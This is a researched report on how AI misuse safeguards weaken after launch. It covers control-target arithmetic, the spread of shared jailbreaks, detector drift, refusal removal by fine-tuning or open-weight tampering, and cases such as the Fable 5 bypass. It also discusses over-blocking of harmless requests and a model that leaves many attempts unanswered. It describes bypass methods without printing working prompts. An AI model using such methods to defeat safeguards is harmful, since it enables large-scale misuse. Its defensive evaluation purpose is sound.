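# How AI safeguards lose effectiveness after launch, and how to keep checking that they meet their targets

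## Risk tolerances, risk indicators and control targets

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm. Safeguards matter most when the model could otherwise give real help with, for example, a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. To release such a model, a developer has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk to a level the developer has said it can accept. That argument rests mostly on tests done before launch. After launch, people find new ways past the safeguards, more customers and products get access, and better tools make the same model more capable. The argument can therefore become unsound even if the safeguards haven't changed.

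### The main kinds of safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards by the job they do. System safeguards stop a person who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep dangerous people away from the model altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. In practice a developer stacks several measures:

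- Refusal training: the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Safety classifiers: separate AI systems screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones.
- Account bans: the developer suspends, and then closes, the accounts of users who keep sending suspicious requests.
- Identity checks: users must prove who they are, which makes it harder to come back under a new name after a ban.
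- Offline monitoring: the developer searches stored conversations afterwards for misuse that no single message gives away.
- Access limits: the developer offers the riskiest capabilities only to vetted customers, or leaves them out of some products.

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. If the developer publishes the model's parameters (making it an open-weight model), anyone can run a copy without classifiers or bans. They can also weaken or remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data.

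Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this capability limitation. Safety engineers in other industries prefer measures of this sort because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains, a protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed. Filtering is hard to do well, though, and developers still rely heavily on guards.

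People usually get past a model's safeguards with a prompting method called a jailbreak. A jailbreak is "universal" if it works across a wide range of harmful requests. To find jailbreaks before others do, developers use a red team of people or programs that try to defeat the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that also pays outsiders for reported jailbreaks and updates its model and classifiers against them every 24 hours. These payments and updates are maintenance safeguards.

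### From a tolerance to a control target

To determine how strong safeguards have to be, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of rare disasters. Most of its writers work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management.

The framework from Campos and colleagues starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that a developer or regulator will accept. Ideally it combines probability and severity over a period, such as less than a given chance of a given sum in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, the framework allows developers or regulators to describe a scenario in words and quantify only its probability, for example at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Aviation has had a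 figure of this kind for decades. The US regulator requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. According to Campos and colleagues, no AI developer had set its tolerance explicitly in early 2025. Each developer's choice of safeguards implied a tolerance, but outsiders mostly could not tell what it was.

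People can't directly observe how close a model is to a risk tolerance, so the next step is to translate the tolerance into things they can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, most often the model's score on dangerous tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. Each KRI is paired with a KCI, and if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach a minimum called the control target.

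The framework gives a fictional example of a risk indicator paired with a control target. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must hold its information security at "level 3" on a published scale, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. That control guards against theft of the model. For misuse by ordinary users, Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how easily people can jailbreak the model, either with a benchmark score in testing or with a monthly count of jailbroken interactions once the model is in use.

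A risk model connects the risk indicator and control target to the risk tolerance. It divides a route to harm into steps and assigns each a probability, usually based on experts' estimates. One question for the experts is which task an AI model would have to succeed at to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points.

Given a risk model, any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and its model's capabilities can work out how good the safeguards must be. One that knows its tolerance and its safeguards can work out how capable a model it may release. Campos and colleagues think the second case is the common one, because few mitigations exist for the gravest risks and developers can mainly vary capability. An outsider can also work out the tolerance from the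 model and its safeguards, since together they imply a level of risk that the developer has accepted, whether or not it has written that level down.

If the developer cannot reach the control target, it must stop development until the controls are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) restates this rule as a pause in development or deployment. For a model already in use, that implies withdrawing it, which can mean restricting it, rolling it back or suspending it.

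Some companies' policies have had the same if-then form. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set required protections for different capability levels, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The substantially rewritten policy of 24 February 2026, covered in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* has a softer condition. When evaluations indicate that a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario, Meta would develop or deploy the model once the company has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards.

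Campos and colleagues also ask for monitoring of both indicators after release. Developers should repeat capability evaluations at fixed intervals and after large increases in training compute, because new prompting methods and tools can raise what a finished model can do. Evaluators should try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and independent third parties should vet the protocols. Developers should also watch indicators outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. Once a model is deployed, they can track real incidents through usage logs, which provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot. The framework suggests setting some thresholds on such incidents, in case the risk model used before launch underestimated the risk.

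### A worked example

An invented model will serve as the example throughout. Without safeguards it would add 0.2 expected large-scale harms a year, or one every five years on average. The developer's tolerance is 0.01 a year, one in a century. Safeguard effectiveness is the share of the unsafeguarded risk that the safeguards remove, and residual risk is what remains:

residual risk = unsafeguarded risk × (1 − effectiveness)

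Setting residual risk equal to the tolerance and solving for effectiveness gives the control target:

control target = 1 − (tolerance ÷ unsafeguarded risk)

In this example, the target is 1 − 0.01/0.2, or 95%. At launch the developer measures 98% effectiveness, which leaves a residual risk of 0.004 per year, or one harm in 250 years. The headroom is the gap between the measurement and the target, here three percentage points.

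| Situation | Unsafeguarded risk per year | Control target | Measured effectiveness | Residual risk per year | Within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.2 | 95% | 98% | 0.004 | Yes |
| Safeguards weaken | 0.2 | 95% | 93% | 0.014 | No |
| Capabilities grow | 0.4 | 97.5% | 98% | 0.008 | Yes, barely |
| Capabilities grow, safeguards slip | 0.4 | 97.5% | 97% | 0.012 | No |

Either part of the pair can fail. Suppose first that jailbreaks spread and the safeguards are 93% effective when re-tested. That five-point drop raises the share of risk they let through from 2% to 7%, so residual risk grows to three and a half times its previous level, reaching 0.014, and exceeds the developer's tolerance.

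If the safeguards stay 98% effective but capability growth doubles the unsafeguarded risk to 0.4, the control target rises from 95% to 97.5%. The safeguards still meet the target, but their headroom shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.5. A drop to 97% effectiveness, which would have kept risk within the tolerance at launch, would now push risk above it. A developer who re-tests only the safeguards will miss this change because they will still be comparing the results with the old 95% target. At 98% effectiveness, the remaining risk exceeds the tolerance once unsafeguarded risk passes 0.5, which is 2.5 times the launch level.

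### Effectiveness is not a block rate

The 98% is different from the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block. Testers usually report the complement of that share, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts at a harmful request that get a harmful answer. A classifier might block 98 of every 100 harmful requests and still remove little of the risk, if the people who get through are the persistent ones and a single universal jailbreak then lets them get answers to everything they ask. The share blocked can also understate how much risk the safeguards remove. Someone who loses an account after every few attempts may give up, even if a fair number of their requests got through.

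Clymer and colleagues show how to estimate risk from safeguard test results. They consider people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts estimate how many attempts occur each year, how much damage a successful one does, how long people are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success rises with time spent. They estimate this last relationship twice, first without the model and then with the model but no safeguards. A red team then measures how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, with a time penalty for each account ban. The calculation adds this time to the time an attacker must spend.

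Suppose an attempt needs 200 answered requests and the attacker can use ten a day. With an unguarded model, that takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days in total, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who would quit between day 20 and day 80 no longer gets that far. Effectiveness is the share of the model's added risk that this delay removes, so it depends on attackers' patience as well as on the classifier. It also depends on the exposure time, which is how long a working jailbreak stays available before the developer blocks it, because that affects how long an attempt takes.

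Block rates also don't show how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. A safeguard that refused everything would score 100%, so any block rate needs to be accompanied by a count of these false positives. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting them, and finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they should strengthen as models improve. Choosing measurements that can stand in for effectiveness after launch is a separate problem.

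### Whether anyone can put a number on the risk

The example assumes that the 0.2 is known, but whether anyone can know such a figure for a real model is disputed. Campos and colleagues, who built the framework, concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. For some dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system, there is no relevant history to calibrate against.

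Some researchers have still tried to convert capability tests into risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), a report with several SaferAI authors, uses AI benchmark scores to estimate the added risk in nine models of cyberattack. SaferAI presented the approach on the forum LessWrong in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, where a reader guessed that asking the experts directly about the final outcome would work better. The reply conceded that relying on just two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and that some experts had found the benchmark task barely relevant to the attack step they had to estimate. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also estimates risk from capability tests, and attaches high uncertainty to every estimate.

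Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right here, because a developer with no estimate of the risk without safeguards cannot tell whether a fall from 98% to 93% matters.

Company practice falls well short of the example. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers, and every one got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as specific abilities that may pose unacceptable risk without effective mitigation. A policy of that kind has a KRI and safeguards but no stated tolerance, so an outsider can check whether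 the company followed its rule but not whether the rule was strict enough.

One partial remedy is a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one to cover capability gains after the assessment, capabilities that tests missed, and safeguards that people manage to circumvent. Companies often leave it out, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The invented model shows roughly how large the margin might have to be. If experts could only place the unsafeguarded risk between 0.05 and 0.5 harms a year, the control target would be between 80% and 98%, and the 98% measured at launch would only just meet the top of that range.

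## How jailbreaks found after launch lower effectiveness

Before launch, perhaps a few dozen specialists search for ways past a model's safeguards, but after launch anyone with an account can do so for as long as the model stays in use. If a product has ten million users and one in ten thousand spends an hour a week trying to jailbreak it, that adds up to 1,000 hours of attempts every week. Most of these users are less skilled than a red team, but their attempts are more varied.

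Outsiders can find a way around a model's safeguards within days of launch, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released the model on 9 June. By 12 June the US government had learned of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, which led to a suspension of almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. It got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Weaker models could do all of this too. A hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after launch, but Anthropic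 denied that it was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On 30 June the company still knew of no universal jailbreak.

### From one finder to many users

Finding a jailbreak is harder than reusing one. Once someone posts a jailbreak, other people can copy it without understanding why it works, and some of them will improve it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced this process through ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

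The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted only one. The users of 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active of these users shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and soon adapted their methods from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. These small families typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts and seven sources, and lasted an average of 208 days. This is probably because people share and rework jailbreaks that succeed, so the ones that spread furthest tend to work. Five of the prompts succeeded on at least 95% of forbidden questions against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

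Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it where the developer might see it. Anyone who monitored only websites and Reddit would have missed it for more than three months.

Copying also makes a jailbreak harder to get rid of, because blocking one version does little if users can produce another in a few minutes. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

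More recent evidence suggests that jailbreaks now transfer less well between models. In 2023, the best prompts written for ChatGPT also succeeded at least 91% of the time on four models from other developers. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial models against 198 jailbreak methods that online communities had shared between January and May 2025, and found limited transfer from one model to another. Limited transfer helps a developer when people jailbreak a competitor's model, but not when users share methods that work on the developer's own. Both studies cover only methods that people were willing to post, and someone planning a serious attack has good reason to keep a working method private.

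### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

A simple extension of the invented model from the previous section shows how far a jailbreak has to spread before it matters. That model's safeguards remove 98% of a risk of 0.2 harms a year, and its control target is 95%. Suppose a universal jailbreak cancels the safeguards completely for anyone who has it, and that people who have it account for a share *f* of the unsafeguarded risk. Then:

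effectiveness = 98% × (1 − *f*)

Effectiveness drops below the target once *f* passes about 3%. If *f* reaches 10%, effectiveness is 88% and residual risk is 0.024 a year, more than twice the tolerance. At 50%, residual risk is about ten times the tolerance.

Some evidence supports the assumption that such a jailbreak cancels the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks that extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have given it. Account bans and offline monitoring might still stop some people who use such a jailbreak.

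The same calculation can be done for time. If every attacker had the jailbreak for 11 days and the risk were spread evenly over the year, those 11 days would use up all the headroom. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since a project that needs 20 days of answers would not finish in 11.

Effectiveness declines gradually when *f* rises slowly, or when people accumulate narrow jailbreaks that each unlock a few kinds of request. It collapses when someone publishes a universal jailbreak that ordinary users can apply, because *f* can then go from almost nothing to a large share within days. A developer that re-tests every few months could catch a gradual decline in time, but it could easily miss a collapse or learn of it from the news.

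### A fixed detector over nine months

The best public measurement of gradual decline comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied a detector, a small language model they had trained to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, much as a safety classifier would. Their data cover February to December 2023 and contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

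The harmless prompts come from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, and Piet and colleagues checked these by hand. They threw out many others, mostly role-play stories that nobody could reuse for a different request, so the original count probably overstates the number of universal jailbreaks. The remaining 3,000 simulate what people might have used each day. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where visitors voted on them, and drew ten a day. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would be likely to find, and half favoured those whose votes were rising fastest, which an experienced user might try. They then paired each jailbreak with its own harmful question.

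A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start. Nine months later it missed 5.5%, because the mix of jailbreaks it faced had changed.

Piet and colleagues compared it with detectors that they retrained every week. One version learned from human labels for all the new prompts, which would be far too expensive in practice. Another used the detector's own guesses as labels, with no human help after the first month. Over the whole period they performed as follows:

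| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 5.5% miss rate is for a detector that blocks one harmless prompt in a thousand. If it could block one in a hundred, it would miss only 2.5% in the final month, but on a service with a million harmless requests a day, it would wrongly block 10,000 of them instead of 1,000. A developer can therefore conceal much of a decline, even from itself, by making the classifier stricter and blocking more harmless requests.

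Retraining the detector on its own guesses worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's detector could still label most of this week's correctly. It also required enough human labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the retrained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, which was worse than without retraining.

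Piet and colleagues also tested the updated detector on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that got harmful answers. A separate monitor took prompts that had produced a harmful answer and checked whether the same wording also got answers to other harmful questions. It caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks, but on the main data it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at 1% false positives. Weekly updates can therefore prevent a gradual decline in effectiveness and still leave the developer exposed to a sudden, severe drop when a new kind of attack appears.

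These numbers aren't a reliable guide to a current model, because the data are from 2023 and cover only single messages that people wrote by hand. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. People attacking a real product spend most of their effort trying to get around its safeguards, so the real decline is probably faster than the measured one. But a missed jailbreak does less harm when the model itself refuses or another safeguard catches it, so a miss rate of 5.5% does not mean that effectiveness has fallen to 94.5%.

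### Expert time needed to break newer systems

Comparisons between systems have often found newer ones harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the later one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then.

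The institute attributes this progress to companies' investment in defences, such as extra classifiers and faster fixes, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition, models' capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness. One example of these defences is Anthropic's first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and answers. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

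Progress has been uneven across types of misuse and across companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, describes one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Systems from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. The institute did not name the two systems behind the 40-fold figure, so some of the difference may be between companies rather than over time. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and adds that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time defenders improved.

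Results since then are mixed. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The institute and other testers failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch. Companies still differ widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, found that the cost of breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

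### When a newer version is easier to break

A newer release can also be easier to jailbreak than the one before it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. A fast scorer picked out apparent successes, and then five judge models, each from a different company, read them. Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four judges found it harmful.

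All three models faced two kinds of attack on every request, with 15,652 attempts per model. One kind rewords the request once, without feedback from the target. The other searches for a wording that works, using the target's replies to guide the next attempt.

| Model | Success rate, all attempts | One-shot attacks | Adaptive search | Cybersecurity requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 3.00% | 8.52% | 9.24% |
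| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.42% | 5.02% | 0.28% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 7.63% | 8.75% | 1.17% |

Fable 5 was clearly more resistant to jailbreaks than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less resistant than either. One-shot attacks, which required the least effort of the attacks compared, succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

Some of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to 56% of the attempts, against 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded at similar rates on all three (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1), but the difference in one-shot attacks persisted. For a control target, not replying is as good as refusing, but it may come with more false positives, which the study did not measure.

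The last column of the table is the most relevant to large-scale harm. On cybersecurity requests, both Fable models were far more robust than Opus 4.8. Attempts succeeded about four times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, though this comparison rests on only 17 and 4 successes, from about 1,450 attempts each. The overall rate is misleading here because it makes Fable 5.1 look less robust than Opus 4.8.

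The exact figures are uncertain. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other models and with a newer attacker model, and considers only the direction of the change defensible, not its size. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring used in real products, which would lower all the rates. Fable 5 performed best no matter how many judges had to agree, but when only one or two were required, the weakest model was Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1.

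The choice of judges may have a large effect on the measured success rates. In the first version of *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the strongest attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. The revised figures are 8.5% and 5.0%. Between the two versions, Franco replaced a panel of three judges, one of which confirmed almost everything, with the panel of five. If that explains the drop, changing the judges moved the result for Opus 4.8 by three percentage points, which equals the invented developer's entire headroom.

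### Which trend matters for a control target

A company's models could start out stronger with every release and still weaken after each one. The findings that safeguards weaken over time and that newer systems often take longer to break are therefore compatible. *JailbreaksOverTime* holds one safeguard fixed as the attacks change, whereas the UK institute compared two different systems, each at about the same age.

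The institute's expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes because the attack was already public, but took 7 hours to break the later one because they had to invent a new attack. If someone published that new attack and the developer did not block it, the next person would need only the time it takes to copy it. In the previous section's example, safeguards lengthened an attacker's project from 20 days to 80, and a published universal jailbreak would shorten it back towards 20.

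A control target applies to the model people are using now, with its current safeguards, so the decline after launch affects whether the target is met. A stronger successor has more headroom at launch, but it doesn't help the older model, which may stay in service for a long time. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. The older model is less capable and so needs less protection, but it still needs its own current measurement. Franco's results also show why a developer shouldn't carry a measurement over from one version to the next, even for a minor update.

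A deployed model's safeguards also change. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Effectiveness at any moment depends on whether fixes like this keep up with new jailbreaks, which a launch test cannot measure.

There is very little public data for estimating how the contest between attackers and developers goes. Piet and colleagues tracked a detector they had built themselves, because privacy restrictions rule out tests on companies' real traffic. The UK institute's comparison gives only one attack time for each system, and Franco tested each model in only one campaign. Shen and colleagues tested old jailbreaks on an updated ChatGPT, but that was in 2023, and developers have had the most time to fix old jailbreaks.

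Repeated benchmarks have not yet filled the gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The previous release had found an increase of 19.8 points for text systems. The 2026 paper warns against reading the smaller increase as rapid progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators all changed between releases.

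None of these studies repeated the same test every month on a single frontier model in public use. Developers could do this, and could use their logs to see which jailbreaks were spreading between tests. Until one of them publishes the results, a developer whose safeguards exceed their effectiveness target by three points at launch has no published rate of decline for estimating how long they will keep meeting it.

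## How wider access and product changes weaken safeguards

Safeguard measurements made at launch apply only to the access routes the developer tested. Developers then add more routes when they sell access through an API (which lets other companies' software send the model requests), connect the model to web search, supply it to partners, publish its weights or let customers fine-tune it. Each route keeps some safeguards and loses others, so the same model can meet its control target on one route and miss it on another.

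Suppose the 98% in the invented model comes from two layers. A safety classifier removes 90% of the risk, and the model's refusals remove 80% of what gets past the classifier. That leaves 20% of 10%, or 2%, of the risk.

| Route | Layers still working | Effectiveness on this route | Share of risk on this route that breaks the 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Classifier and refusals | 98% | None |
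| Fine-tuning service, refusals gone | Classifier | 90% | 37.5% |
| Developer interface without the classifier | Refusals | 80% | 16.7% |
| Published weights, refusals gone | Neither | 0% | 3.1% |

Overall effectiveness is the average across routes, weighted by each route's share of the unsafeguarded risk. The last column shows how much of the risk has to move from the chat product to the weaker route before the average drops below 95%. People who want to cause harm will look for the weakest route, so its share of the risk can be large even if few ordinary customers use it. A new route can also bring new users, which raises the unsafeguarded risk and therefore the control target.

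### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets a customer upload examples and use a private copy of the model trained on them. The copy stays on the developer's computers. Most customers want something harmless, such as answers in their company's style.

A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. The model gains most of that knowledge earlier, in pretraining on an enormous body of text, and refusal training changes when the model uses it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" around capabilities that a little more training can bring back. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that nothing protects the parameters behind refusals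 from later changes, so training for any purpose can overwrite them.

By 2023, several research groups had shown that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could override safety training. More recent work suggests that screening customers' uploads for such examples offers only limited protection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that used only ten question-and-answer pairs, all of them harmless. The attack greatly reduced refusals in the small models tested, although models with stronger initial safety training may keep more of them. Screening for harmful content is unlikely to stop such an upload.

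A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), describes how attackers can assemble a dataset in which no single example looks suspicious. It also describes how unusual but harmless data can weaken safety about as much as a deliberate attack, so honest customers can remove a model's refusals without knowing it.

The developer therefore has to test each fine-tuned copy of the model as well as the training data. One way is to send each copy a fixed set of harmful requests before the customer can use it. This should catch most accidental damage, but it is less effective against a customer who trains in behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

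A developer that hosts the model can also repair it, by mixing safety examples into the customer's training data or by retraining the customer's copy afterwards. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes repairing the model with a single example. If that works on large models, restoring refusals could take as little effort as removing them, but attackers might then look for training whose effects survive the repair.

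Classifiers outside the model keep working even if its refusals fail, and account bans and offline monitoring also remain. But in the invented model, the classifier previously needed to remove only 90% of the risk. For fine-tuned copies it has to remove 95% by itself, so the share it misses must fall from 10% to 5%. The developer could make the classifier stricter for these copies and accept more false positives, or offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers. Either way, it should measure the classifier again on fine-tuned copies, since their answers may look different from those the classifier was trained to recognise.

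### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies on which the developer cannot log use, run classifiers or ban accounts. The developer can release patches, but users can choose not to install them, and it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. The only safeguards left are those inside the model, which users can weaken by altering the model.

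*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of how well such safeguards survive. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models agreed to everything but had become too incompetent to give much real help.

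All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack on each, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened. Developers estimating how well an open-weight model's safeguards work should probably assume that refusals offer no protection, at least against anyone with modest technical skill.

Hossain and colleagues also repeat a warning about published defences. The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters. When other people attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand several hundred steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that some attacks require no training, so a defence tested only against fine-tuning can look stronger than it is. It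 also finds that current defences do not remove the harmful knowledge the model learned in pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored some. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

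The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the other defences in the comparison. This is probably because hostile training usually revives knowledge a model already has, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model that knowledge.

The result has limits. The models were small, and the test was a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons, which is only a proxy for the ability to help build one. The 300 million tokens are also less than a thousandth of the text the models first learned from, so a well-funded group could go further. And O'Brien and colleagues were attacking their own defence, as in earlier work whose claims turned out too optimistic. Still, their defence is the most promising of the methods described here for a model whose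 weights anyone can download.

With every other safeguard gone, the developer has to bring the model's own risk within the tolerance by removing capability alone. For the invented model, that would mean cutting the risk from 0.2 harms a year to 0.01.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a milder form of data removal for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of roughly three trillion parameters that it released in October 2026. The model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during development, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this improvement to security-related material in two later stages of training. It removed that material and kept the general coding tasks.

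Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its in-house test, a model gets three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The score therefore rose by 48 points instead of 57, which means the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the increase.

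Two differences from the biology experiment may explain the small effect. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so the cuts came after the model had learned a great deal. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than knowledge of biological threats overlaps with the rest of biology, and Moonshot wanted to keep the programming. The comparison covers only the model as released, so it doesn't show how much further training it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. The uncut version shows the same base can reach 90.5% if someone puts such material back.

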